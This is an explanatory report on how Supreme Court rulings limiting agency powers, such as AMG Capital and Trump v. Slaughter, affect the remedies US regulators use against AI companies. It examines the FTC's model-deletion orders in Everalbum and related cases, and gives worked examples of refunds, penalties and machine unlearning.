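# How court limits on agency powers shape the remedies regulators use against AI companies

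## What regulators can order and where the power comes from

Federal agencies in the United States police companies by enforcing laws that Congress passes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees financial markets, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone and broadcast services. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has removed or narrowed several of these agencies' powers, including the FTC's power to win refunds for consumers in court and the SEC's power to fine people for fraud without a jury. In the same years regulators began bringing cases against companies that build or use AI. Some of the resulting orders were unusual, such as those in which the FTC made companies destroy models they had trained. In June 2026 the federal government used an export-control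 letter to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

The first development may seem to have caused the second, and at least one legal scholar has suggested this for the FTC. Judging that suggestion requires knowing something about what an agency may order and who gave it the power to do so.

### Old statutes for a new technology

An agency has only the powers that a statute grants it, and a court can throw out an order that goes further. The FTC acquired its powers piecemeal. Congress created the agency in 1914 with a single means of enforcement: after a hearing, it could order a company to stop. A company that ignored the order paid no fine. The FTC had to ask a court to issue an order of its own, and only defiance of the court brought punishment. As Villafranco and deLorimier (2025), in *FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, recount, Congress added fines for breaking an FTC order in 1938, court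 injunctions in 1973, and both fines for breaking FTC rules and lawsuits for refunds in 1975. (The two lawyers defend companies in FTC cases and want the agency's orders to expire sooner.)

Congress has taken no comparable step for AI. Of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI that its members have introduced since 2017, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. None of those laws gave any agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, did not supply that authority either, because a president can tell agencies how to use their existing powers but cannot give them new ones over private companies. The order asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for 30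 days before wider release, but participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order stops short of licensing.

The government's power over AI companies comes from laws about consumer fraud, phone calls, securities and exports, and an agency has to show that one of those laws covers the conduct it wants to stop. Trump was therefore partly right when he argued that no new law is needed because "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" When Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted him in September, no AI safety bill had enough support to pass. By December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous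 models, but all three were still proposals.

### The remedies

A remedy is what a regulator or court makes a lawbreaker do: stop, pay, delete, report or change a product.

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a company that disobeys commits contempt of court. The FTC obtained one against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that barred it from using facial recognition in its stores. A cease-and-desist order also requires a company to stop doing something, but the agency issues it without going to court, either after an administrative case (an in-house trial before a judge who works for the agency) or by agreement. In 2019 the FTC issued one against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users.

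Most companies settle. A consent order makes the settlement binding, usually without an admission of liability or a ruling on the law. The photo-storage company Everalbum accepted one in 2021. A company that accepts a consent order also waives its right to court review. Besides banning the conduct in the complaint, the order often bans related conduct, which lawyers call "fencing-in" relief, and requires the company to keep records and report on its compliance. Villafranco and deLorimier object most to how long the orders last. FTC administrative orders last 20 years and those a federal court enters have no end date, which is a long time in an industry whose products change every few months.

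Some remedies require the wrongdoer to pay money. Restitution repays victims. Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, agreed in 2023 to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds after the FTC accused it of letting staff watch private videos and of training algorithms on them without permission. Disgorgement takes the wrongdoer's unlawful profits, regardless of how much victims lost. A civil penalty is a fine meant to punish or deter, and it is separate from any repayment. The FCC imposed one over robocalls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary.

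Model deletion is an order to destroy an AI model or algorithm. Lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement, on the theory that a company should not keep benefiting from a model built from data it had no right to. Legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in a review of two articles on the remedy for the online journal Jotwell, traces it to the Cambridge Analytica order. That order covered the harvested data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from it.

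### The FTC's tools

The FTC has brought more of these AI cases than any other agency, and its powers come with the most intricate conditions. The FTC (2025) sets them out in an overview of its authority. Nearly all of its powers come from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Neither test mentions any technology, so Section 5 covers false promises about training data just as it covers false promises about household appliances.

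| Tool | What it yields | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | The legal ground for a case; no money by itself | The FTC has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law |
| Cease-and-desist order | A binding order to stop; no fine for past conduct | The FTC wins an administrative case, or the company signs a consent agreement |
| Penalty for breaking an order | A civil penalty for each violation | A final order exists, the company breaks it, and the government sues in federal court |
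| Penalty for breaking a rule | A civil penalty for each violation | The FTC has a rule against the practice, the company knew or should have known that the practice was unlawful, and the government sues in federal court |
| Section 13(b) | A temporary or permanent injunction; no refunds since 2021 | The FTC has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to |
| Section 19 | Refunds, damages or cancelled contracts | The company broke a rule, or the FTC has a final cease-and-desist order and then proves in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |

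If a company trains a chatbot on customers' emails after promising not to, and no FTC rule covers the case, the FTC can go straight to court under Section 13(b) and get an injunction, but no money. To get refunds, it must first win a cease-and-desist order in an administrative case, wait for any appeals to end, and then file a second lawsuit under Section 19. The company faces fines only if it breaks the order, so it may keep everything it earned from a first offense.

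The FTC can seek penalties immediately when conduct breaks a more specific consumer statute that treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule. Many statutes do this, including the federal law on children's online privacy. In 2022, Weight Watchers paid a $1.5 million penalty under that law and agreed to delete algorithms built from children's data. The FTC can also fine a company that was never party to a case if the company knew the agency had already declared the same practice illegal. The agency must have litigated the earlier case to a decision, so a consent order with one AI company does not expose its competitors to fines for doing the same thing.

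### Four ways to contest an agency's power

An agency acts on contested authority when the legal basis for its power is disputed. Sometimes the doubt exists only because no court has ruled on the question, as with model deletion. According to Kaminski's review, model deletion has barely come up in litigation because the companies that accepted it had settled. When companies do contest an agency's power, the dispute takes one of four forms.

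A company can challenge a remedy by arguing that the statute does not provide for it. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b), which mentions only injunctions, does not let the FTC collect refunds. Companies could object to model deletion on similar grounds, since the FTC Act does not mention it. Copyright law, by contrast, expressly lets courts order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies. Congress can also add a missing remedy later, as it has done for the SEC but not for the FTC. The law firm Cooley's *AMG v. FTC* notes that Congress restored the SEC's power to seek disgorgement almost four years after the first of two Supreme Court rulings limiting it. The Court then read that power broadly in *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided on June 4, 2026, holding unanimously that the SEC can take unlawful profits without proving that investors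 lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*).

Other disputes concern what a statute means. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as Chevron deference after the case that established it. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. This matters for AI because much of agencies' work in this area involves applying decades-old statutes to products that the lawmakers had never seen.

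Even when a statute clearly authorizes a remedy, the procedure for imposing it can violate the Constitution. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the SEC could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury trial in such cases. On the same day as *Sripetch*, the Court upheld the FCC's fines by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the difference. The SEC could collect its fines directly, for example by garnishing wages. An FCC fine is not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins a trial, with a jury if the company wants one and no deference to the FCC's findings. The FCC can therefore still impose fines, but a company can now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government considers the case worth taking to trial.

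The fourth dispute is over whether the president can remove the officials who use the power. Congress had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause, and a 1935 ruling, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld the protection. President Trump removed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled for him by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's*. The majority reasoned that an agency that writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar bodies probably now serve at the president's pleasure. The Federal Reserve is an exception because of its distinct history.

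The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* left the FTC with every tool in the table but gave the president control over whether to use them or drop a case. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, and the three dissenters raised the concern that Congress might never have granted such broad powers to an agency it did not expect to be independent. Gorsuch added that taking those powers back would be hard because a president would probably veto any bill that did so.

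### The substitution claim

Kaminski suggested the link between the rulings and the unusual remedies in a review published in September 2025. She observed that the FTC ordered model deletion at a faster pace after losing its monetary remedies in 2021, while Slaughter and another commissioner, Rohit Chopra, were promoting deletion as a deterrent. She wrote that the commissioners "may have been constructing a replacement enforcement tool". She raised this possibility as something missing from the two articles under review, and based it on the sequence of events and the commissioners' advocacy. The broader substitution claim is that regulators turned to unusual remedies because courts had removed the usual ones.

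Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that deletion, though also called algorithmic disgorgement, is a kind of injunction. It changes what a company may do from now on, whereas disgorgement takes money for past conduct. Section 13(b) still allows injunctions after *AMG*. If he is right, deletion would have appealed to the FTC because it was among the few costly remedies the agency could still seek in court on a first offense.

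The timing of the FTC's deletion orders gives mixed evidence on whether the loss of refunds in *AMG* encouraged their use. Kaminski's *Jotwell* review lists seven orders: Cambridge Analytica in 2019, Everalbum in 2021, Weight Watchers in 2022, Ring and Edmodo in 2023, and Rite Aid and Avast in 2024. The first came two years before *AMG*, from a commission with a Republican majority, so the loss of refunds cannot have created the remedy, though it could still have made the FTC use it more. The agency also had warning that it might lose refunds, because an appeals court had ruled in 2019 that Section 13(b) did not allow them and a second agreed in 2020. The FTC's leadership changed in 2021, and the new leaders might have ordered more deletions whatever the Supreme Court did.

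A better check is whether the FTC could have obtained money in the same case. Deletion can replace a refund or a fine only where neither was available. The Weight Watchers case is evidence against the claim, because the agency obtained both a penalty and a deletion order. Ring is weaker evidence against it, since a company may agree in a settlement to pay money that a court could not have ordered. A deletion order in a case with no rule violation and no payment would support the claim. Deletion was also only one of the options left to the FTC. Cooley's lawyers expected the agency to respond to *AMG* by using Section 19, newer statutes that carried penalties, and partnerships with state governments, which can often win refunds under their own laws.

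The remaining test is how agencies act after a court upholds one of their tools. If losing ordinary remedies is what pushes agencies toward unusual ones, an agency that keeps its ordinary remedies should have little need for the others. The two rulings of June 4, 2026 allow this comparison for the SEC and the FCC, though only over a few months so far. They are less useful for understanding the FTC, which issued the deletion orders and still cannot win refunds under Section 13(b). The orders the FTC has given up itself are better evidence. When it gives up an order that no court has struck down, as it did with the AI writing service Rytr, a change of policy is a likelier explanation than a lost power.

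## AMG Capital v. FTC: the loss of court-ordered refunds

The FTC lost its refund power under Section 13(b) in a case about payday loans. Scott Tucker controlled companies that made these small, short-term loans online. Their terms suggested that a customer who borrowed $300 would repay $390. Under the fine print, the loan renewed automatically unless the customer opted out, and someone who missed this could end up paying $975. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the companies made more than 5 million loans between 2008 and 2012, with over $1.3 billion in deceptive charges.

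The FTC sued in 2012, going directly to federal court instead of through its administrative process, and asked for an injunction and money under Section 13(b). The judge decided the case without a trial and ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion, which the FTC had to use for refunds first. An appeals court upheld the award because its own precedents allowed it, although two of its judges doubted that those precedents were right. On April 22, 2021, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

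By then the FTC depended on Section 13(b). It had begun asking for refunds under the provision in the late 1970s, and for decades no appeals court refused. In fiscal year 2019 its federal court cases produced $723.2 million in refunds and surrendered profits, while it issued only 21 final administrative orders.

### The Court's argument

Justice Stephen Breyer began by noting that Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, which usually govern future conduct, whereas restitution makes up for past harm. He conceded that the word "injunction" alone might not settle the matter, because the Court had sometimes let judges award money under similar language. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) notes that he said little to defend the distinction between injunctions and restitution, even though appeals judge Diane Wood had disputed it in an earlier case.

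Breyer also considered the rest of Section 13(b), which lets the FTC sue when it believes a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. That phrase describes present and future conduct. Most of the section concerns temporary orders that halt a practice while an administrative case proceeds, and the permanent injunction appears only in a proviso at the end. Breyer wrote that reading a refund power into that proviso would "allow a small statutory tail to wag a very large dog."

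Breyer's best evidence was Section 19, which Congress passed two years after Section 13(b). Section 19 expressly allows refunds, but where no rule covers the conduct, the FTC must obtain a final order and prove dishonesty or fraud. It must also open its administrative case within three years of the violation and sue for refunds within one year of the final order. Breyer thought it highly unlikely that Congress would have set these conditions if the FTC could already collect the same money without meeting them.

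The FTC relied on a 1946 ruling, *Porter v. Warner Holding*, in which the Court had allowed repayment under a wartime price-control law that authorized injunctions. Breyer answered that courts must read each statute as a whole, and that the rest of the FTC Act indicated that Section 13(b) did not authorize repayment. The agency also argued that Congress had accepted its interpretation, since most appeals courts had agreed with it and Congress had amended the act in 1994 and 2006 without objecting. But the 1994 changes to Section 13(b) concerned procedural matters such as where the FTC could sue, and the 2006 changes did not alter the section. Finally, the FTC argued that an injunction alone lets wrongdoers keep what they took. Breyer replied that the agency was free to ask Congress for more power.

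### What happened to cases already in court

The ruling immediately affected lawsuits that the FTC had already filed. *Post-AMG Scorecard (Updated)*, by Kelley Drye, a law firm that defends companies against the agency, tracks 33 of them until early August 2021. Appeals courts cancelled awards that the FTC had won. In a case against Publishers Business Services that began in 2008, the court kept the injunction but threw out the monetary award. Tucker's case went back to the trial judge, who said she would lift the freeze on the defendants' assets.

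In other cases the FTC gave up its claim for money. It withdrew the claim against Surescripts, an electronic prescription company, and agreed that the court should strike the one against LendingClub, an online lender. LendingClub and the FTC then told the judge that settlement talks would be more "fruitful", and they settled within a month. In a case against Raging Bull, which sold stock tips, the agency dropped several defendants because it could no longer recover their assets.

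The FTC's lawyers also sought money under other statutes and rules. They relied instead on the agency's rule on mail, internet and telephone orders in the case against QYK Brands, and they sought civil penalties from RCG Advances, a financing company, under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law. In *FTC v. Cardiff*, the switch came too late. The judge agreed that another statute could have supported a claim for money but ruled that the FTC had waived it, largely because the agency had calculated damages only under Section 13(b).

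After the ruling, companies could still agree to refunds that courts could no longer order under Section 13(b). The sellers in a case against Golden Sunrise Nutraceutical did so in a June 2021 settlement that cited Section 13(b) as the basis for the payment.

Some defendants argued that *AMG* had taken away injunctions too. Neora, a marketing company, asked a Texas judge to dismiss the FTC's whole case, but she dismissed only the claim for money and let the agency continue to seek an injunction. A company that has already stopped the conduct has a better argument, because Section 13(b) applies to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Before *AMG*, FTC commissioners quoted in the National Law Review were already complaining that companies under investigation routinely claimed immunity on this ground, even when they had stopped only after learning of the investigation.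 If an AI company fixes a false claim as soon as the FTC contacts it, a Section 13(b) lawsuit may bring neither a refund nor an injunction.

This record gives the substitution claim limited support. The FTC looked for substitutes, but in the first few months it mostly found other ways to get money.

### The remaining routes to money

The administrative route under Section 19 is slow, but it can recover more than Section 13(b) did because it lets courts award damages, which can cover losses beyond the purchase price. Rohit Chopra and Samuel Levine, in *The Case for Resurrecting the FTC Act's Penalty Offense Authority* (2021), could not find a case in which the FTC had asked for such damages. Chopra had left the commission shortly before the article appeared, and Levine ran its consumer protection bureau.

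The FTC has a faster route when a company breaks an FTC rule or a statute that Congress has tied to those rules, such as the children's online privacy law. It can then go straight to court for refunds under Section 19 as well as for penalties. Another such statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), requires sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the important terms and get the customer's consent before charging.

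ROSCA could apply to many AI products because many are sold by monthly subscription, but its scope is disputed. The statute plainly covers a hidden renewal fee. Some commissioners also appeared willing to apply it to false claims about the product, reasoning that what a product does is a material term of the sale. Kelley Drye's *Two Firsts for FTC Civil Penalty Enforcement* warns that, under this reading, any advertiser offering automatic renewal could face penalties for ordinary misrepresentations. The broad reading would restore much of what the FTC lost in *AMG*, though only for products sold by subscription.

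Chopra and Levine favored a third route, the power to seek penalties from a company that knows the FTC has found the same practice illegal in a litigated order. Congress created this power in 1975, and the FTC had rarely used it since the 1980s. To show that a company knew, the agency mails it a "notice of penalty offenses," which lists practices it has found illegal. The earlier finding never expires, so a decades-old case about mail-order schools can support a notice to a school that advertises online. According to the FTC's *Notices of Penalty Offenses* (2021), a company that received a notice and broke the law anyway faced penalties of up to $43,792 per violation. Covington's *FTC Relies on ROSCA and Notices of Penalty Offenses* (2023) reports that the agency sent hundreds of notices in October 2021 about money-making schemes, endorsements and education.

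WealthPress, a seller of investment advice, received two of these notices. In January 2023 the FTC announced that the company would refund more than $1.2 million and pay a $500,000 penalty, the first from a recipient of the notice on money-making schemes and the first under ROSCA.

Defendants have strong protections on this route. They can have a jury decide whether they broke the law, dispute whether their conduct resembles the conduct in the earlier case, and challenge the FTC's original finding. Under a 1988 ruling, the earlier order must also have specifically called the practice unfair or deceptive. The route is hardest to use against novel practices. Before using it against a new kind of AI deception, the FTC would have to litigate a first case to a final order, but most companies settle.

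The article also helps date the FTC's interest in stronger remedies, because Chopra released a paper with the same title in November 2020, more than five months before *AMG*. He and Levine considered Section 13(b) too weak even with refunds, because a swindler who stole $1 million would usually have to give back no more than $1 million. They also pointed out that the FTC had settled privacy cases against Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 for no money. The harm in such cases is hard to measure in dollars, especially when users pay nothing for the service. *AMG* therefore limited the FTC most in cases about products people paid for, and much less in cases about misused data, which led to most of the model deletion orders. That weakens the substitution claim, although the timing of Chopra's paper does not rule it out, since appeals courts had begun to reject refunds before he released it.

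### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an AI tax app for a one-time payment of $50 and falsely advertises that accountants check every return. It sells the app to 200,000 people and takes in $10 million. No FTC rule covers the claim. The table shows how much the agency could recover by each route and under what conditions.

| Route | What else must be true | Refunds | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
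| Section 13(b), before April 22, 2021 | Nothing | Up to $10 million | None |
| Section 13(b), now | Nothing | None | None |
| Administrative case, then Section 19 | A reasonable person would have known the claim was dishonest or fraudulent | Up to $10 million | None |
| ROSCA | The app renews automatically and the company hid the terms | Up to $10 million | Yes |
| Notice of penalty offenses | The company knew that the FTC had condemned the same practice in a litigated order | None by this route alone | Yes |
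| Children's privacy law | The app collected children's data without a parent's consent | Only for losses from the data collection | Yes |

The company's claim about accountants is a plain lie, so the FTC could probably meet the Section 19 standard, but delay might still reduce the amount it recovers. If the company sold 50,000 copies a year for four years and the agency opened its administrative case at the end of the fourth, the first year's sales would fall outside the three-year limit, and the most it could recover in refunds would drop to $7.5 million. The company might also have spent the money by the time the FTC reached its second lawsuit. If wrong returns cost buyers an average of $30 each in late fees, the agency could in theory ask for another $6 million in damages.

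The penalties are harder to predict. If a court treated each sale as a separate violation, the 2021 maximum of $43,792 would produce a ceiling of about $8.8 billion, which is too high to help predict the penalty for a company that took in $10 million. WealthPress paid a penalty equal to about 40 percent of its refunds, and the same proportion here would be roughly $4 million. To seek penalties, the FTC must also refer the case to the Justice Department, which can file it or return it to the FTC.

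If a company sold a similar app to adults as a one-time purchase and had received no notice, the FTC would have only the two-step route. The agency would then often have to choose between years of litigation and a settlement that includes no money.

### Why the SEC kept its power

The SEC would have an easier time if the same company had lied to investors. Since the 1970s, courts have ordered people who break the securities laws to give up their profits, a remedy called disgorgement. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Decides SEC May Obtain Disgorgement Without Showing Investor Loss* explains that courts have found the authority for this in a provision that lets the SEC seek "equitable relief." That term is broader than "injunction." In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld the practice but held that the SEC could generally take only net profits and that courts had to award them for victims.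 Congress then wrote disgorgement into the securities statute in January 2021, three months before *AMG*.

*Liu* left unclear whether "for victims" meant that investors had to have lost money. An appeals court in New York said they did, and courts in Boston and San Francisco disagreed. The D&O Diary's *U.S. Supreme Court* (2026) notes that the SEC did not oppose the defendant's request for Supreme Court review because it wanted the conflict resolved. In *Sripetch*, the Court ruled that investors need not have lost money. It relied on traditional equitable principles, which "do not require a showing of pecuniary loss", as Cadigan and colleagues quote Justice Neil Gorsuch. If the tax app's founders used the same lie to sell shares and made $6 million after expenses, the SEC could seek all $6 million even if every investor had made a profit.

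The SEC's disgorgement power can still be challenged. Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms* notes that it is unresolved whether defendants can insist on a jury.

The two agencies fared differently mainly because Congress wrote their statutes differently. The Court found a monetary remedy in the text of the securities laws but not in Section 13(b), so the rulings do not show a general hostility to agencies that seek money.

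### Congress has not repaired Section 13(b)

Within weeks of *AMG*, members of Congress had a bill to restore the FTC's refund power. It would have allowed refunds and disgorgement under Section 13(b), covered violations up to ten years old, and applied to pending cases. The House passed it in July 2021. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar bill in May 2022, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 13(b) FTC Authority Restoration Bill* (2022), but it never became law. Senator Maria Cantwell introduced the proposal for the third time in April 2026, and Representative Jan Schakowsky reintroduced the House bill on July 30. In October Schakowsky proposed a broader overhaul of the agency, according to *Schakowsky, Castor Introduce Legislation to Modernize FTC and Strengthen Consumer Protections* (2026). Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026,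 although the FTC's Republican chair had agreed that Congress should move quickly, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers*.

Cantwell's strongest statistic is that the FTC refunded $11.2 billion in the five years before the ruling and $2 billion in the five years after. The comparison probably overstates the ruling's effect. At the 2019 rate of $723 million a year, court cases would have brought in about $3.6 billion over five years, so a few very large cases must account for much of the earlier total. Kelley Drye's *Senate Commerce Committee Chair Pushes One-Sided 13(b) Fix* objected that a 2022 committee report had counted many settlements that the FTC never litigated under Section 13(b). Even compared with $3.6 billion, refunds fell by almost half, while reported fraud losses rose from $5.8 billion in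 2021 to $15.9 billion in 2025.

Some critics of the bills would accept refunds with limits. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, suggested that Congress add Section 19's condition, so that a company would owe money only if a reasonable person would have known its conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Cooper and Kobayashi (2023), in *The Limits of Antitrust Remedies*, defend weak remedies on principle. They argue that because the FTC Act is vague, companies cannot always tell in advance what is illegal, and the threat of a large award may deter harmless conduct. They add that if the first offense costs little, companies can afford to fight in court, and their cases clarify the law.

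Cooper and Kobayashi were writing about antitrust, but their reasoning also fits some AI disputes, such as whether it is unfair to train a model on customers' data after quietly changing a privacy policy. It does little to justify letting the tax app's seller keep its $10 million, because inventing accountants is clearly deceptive even without a court ruling. Under the Chamber's version of the bill, the FTC could recover that money in a single lawsuit, while companies in the less clear data cases would probably still owe nothing for a first offense.

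## Everalbum: deleting models built on wrongly collected data

On April 22, 2021, *AMG* ended the FTC's power to obtain refunds under Section 13(b). Two weeks later, the FTC finalized a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. Everalbum paid no money but had to delete the face recognition models it had built with its users' photos. The FTC had accepted these terms in January, when it could still ask courts for refunds, so they were not a response to the ruling.

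### The photo app and its models

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, about 12 million people had installed Everalbum's app Ever, which stored their photos and videos online. In February 2017 the company added a feature called Friends, which used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. It turned the feature on for all mobile app users and gave them no way to turn it off. In May 2018 it began asking users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union whether they wanted face recognition, and kept the feature off unless they agreed. Users elsewhere got the same choice only in April 2019. Of the roughly 300,000 people who answered, about a quarter said no.

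The FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving users in two ways. From July 2018, a help article on the company's website suggested that face recognition ran only if a user had turned it on, although most users at that time could not turn it off. Everalbum also told users that closing an account would permanently delete their photos, but until October 2019 it kept everything uploaded by the about 36,000 people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

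Meanwhile, Everalbum was developing its own face recognition technology. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it made four training sets by combining millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets. It tested and then discarded its models from fall 2017 and April 2018. It sent a June 2018 model to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, for accuracy tests. For the August 2019 set, it used only photos from people who had agreed to face recognition. It put the model trained on that set into Ever and into a service it sold to businesses, under the name Paravision, for uses such as security and payments.

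The two charges are only loosely connected to the models. By the time Everalbum posted the misleading article, it had compiled every training set except the one from August 2019, when every user had a choice. It also left closed accounts out of all four sets. The pop-up that asked for permission mentioned only albums "of you and your friends", so people who agreed to it had not agreed to train a product for corporate customers. This was another possible complaint, but the FTC did not make it a charge.

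### The order

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete its face embeddings, the strings of numbers that software uses to represent a face, unless the user had expressly consented to them. By the same deadline, it had to delete every model and algorithm it had "developed in whole or in part" with images or other biometric information from Ever's users.

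Everalbum could keep face embeddings of people who had consented, but the order's definition of the models it had to delete made no exception for photos from those people. The model from August 2019 therefore had to be deleted too. The definition also set no minimum number of user photos, so one user's photo among millions of public ones would have been enough to require a model's deletion.

The company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, for each deletion. It could keep material that another law or a lawsuit required it to preserve, provided it listed what it was keeping and why, and confirmed the deletion within 30 days after the obligation ended. The order also requires Everalbum to get users' express consent, separately from its privacy policy, before it trains face recognition on their biometric information again.

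All five commissioners, three of them Republicans, voted for the proposed order. The FTC warned that each violation of the final order could cost up to $43,280. Ever had closed by then, as MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* reported, so the order mattered mainly to the business that continued as Paravision.

### Why a model outlives its data

Everalbum had to delete the models separately because a trained model no longer needs the data it learned from. Training runs examples through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the errors shrink. The weights are stored in a separate file, so deleting the photos does not change them. IAPP's *Explaining model disgorgement* calls a trained model "baked".

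Suppose a courier company uses a model with a single weight, which it multiplies by distance to predict delivery time. It has records of three trips: 1 mile in 2 minutes, 2 miles in 4 minutes and 3 miles in 9 minutes. The weight that fits them best by least squares is 37/14, or about 2.6 minutes per mile. If the company deletes its record of the 3-mile trip, the model still predicts 2.6 minutes per mile. Refitting it to the other two trips would change the weight to 2.

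The courier company could reach that answer without starting over. The 37 is the sum of each distance times its duration, and the 14 is the sum of the squared distances. The 3-mile trip contributed 27 to the first sum and 9 to the second, and subtracting them leaves 10/5, or 2. Nobody can do the same with a large neural network. It may have hundreds of billions of weights, and each adjustment in training depends on earlier ones, so one photo's influence spreads through the network without leaving a record.

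A model's weights sometimes retain its training data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes how Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 pieces of its training data word for word. Models can also infer people's health or religion, among other things, even when those people's information was never in the training data. Deleting the original records doesn't prevent either problem.

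### Removing the data's influence

The surest way to remove some data's influence is to retrain the model without it, which for a large model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Machine unlearning researchers are looking for cheaper methods. One, called SISA, splits the training data into parts and trains a separate small model on each, so removing a record requires retraining only the small model that used it. The company must set up its training this way from the start, so SISA can't be applied to a model that was already trained another way.

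Other methods adjust the weights of a finished model so that it stops reproducing particular material. Weijia Shi and colleagues tested several of them in 2024 for a benchmark called MUSE. Wilf-Townsend reports that most failed to stop the models from leaking information about the data the methods were meant to remove, and that the process could make the models worse at other tasks. Newer methods may do better.

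Even perfect unlearning might not satisfy the law. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a developer would be liable even if its altered model behaved exactly like one that never saw the disputed data. They say the unlawful copying was complete when the developer downloaded the data and trained on it. A thief who returns stolen property may get a lighter punishment, they write, but has still committed theft. Their argument mostly concerns copyright and assumes that training without permission infringes, which courts have not settled.

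Beyond the question of liability, a regulator choosing a remedy has to decide whether a model cleaned of the wrongly collected data would still give the company something it should not have. The Everalbum order made that question irrelevant because it covered any model "developed in part" with the photos. Everalbum would have had to delete such a model even if the photos' influence had been completely removed from it.

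### Deletion before and after *AMG*

The table compares Everalbum with five other cases in which the FTC required a company to delete models because of how it had obtained or used data. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt and did not contest its case, so the FTC issued that order without a settlement. The other five companies, including Everalbum, settled. The FTC also ordered deletion in its 2024 case against Rite Aid, where its objections included the harm the pharmacy's system did to customers.

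| Company and date | Statute | Money | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, November 2019 | Section 5 | None | Data harvested from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum, accepted January 2021, final May 2021 | Section 5 | None | Photos from closed accounts, face embeddings made without consent, and all models trained on users' images |
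| Weight Watchers and its app Kurbo, March 2022 | Children's privacy law and Section 5 | $1.5 million penalty | Data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and models built with it |
| Ring, June 2023 | Section 5 | $5.8 million for refunds | Customers' video recordings, and models built by reviewing them, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| Edmodo, an education platform, June 2023 | Children's privacy law | $6 million penalty, suspended because the company could not pay | Models built with children's data |
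| Avast, a maker of antivirus software, June 2024 | Section 5 | $16.5 million | Browsing data, and models, algorithms or software based on it |

The FTC does not seem to have used deletion to replace the money it lost in *AMG*, because the remedy does not appear mainly in later cases where the agency could not get paid. The only two cases in the table without a monetary award took shape before the ruling: the FTC issued the Cambridge Analytica order in 2019 and accepted Everalbum's terms in January 2021. Weight Watchers and Edmodo had broken the children's privacy law, so the FTC could seek penalties from them, and it required deletion as well. Edmodo did not have to pay, but only because it lacked the money. Ring and Avast both agreed to pay, even though *AMG* had taken away the FTC's quickest route to refunds.

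Three other settlements fit the claim better. In 2024 and January 2025, the FTC required X-Mode, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, which sold people's location data, to delete products built with it. These were Section 5 cases, and none of the companies paid anything. But the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum cases had also ended in deletion without payment, while the FTC still had its refund power. People do not pay data brokers to collect their location, so there would be no purchase price to refund even if Section 13(b) allowed refunds.

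The timing also does not suggest that the agency rushed to use deletion after *AMG*. In the two years after the ruling, Weight Watchers was the only company to accept a new deletion order. The other orders came between mid-2023 and January 2025, before the agency retreated from the remedy in 2026. Investigations take time, so this does not rule out an effect, but the agency should have needed a substitute for its lost remedies most right after the ruling.

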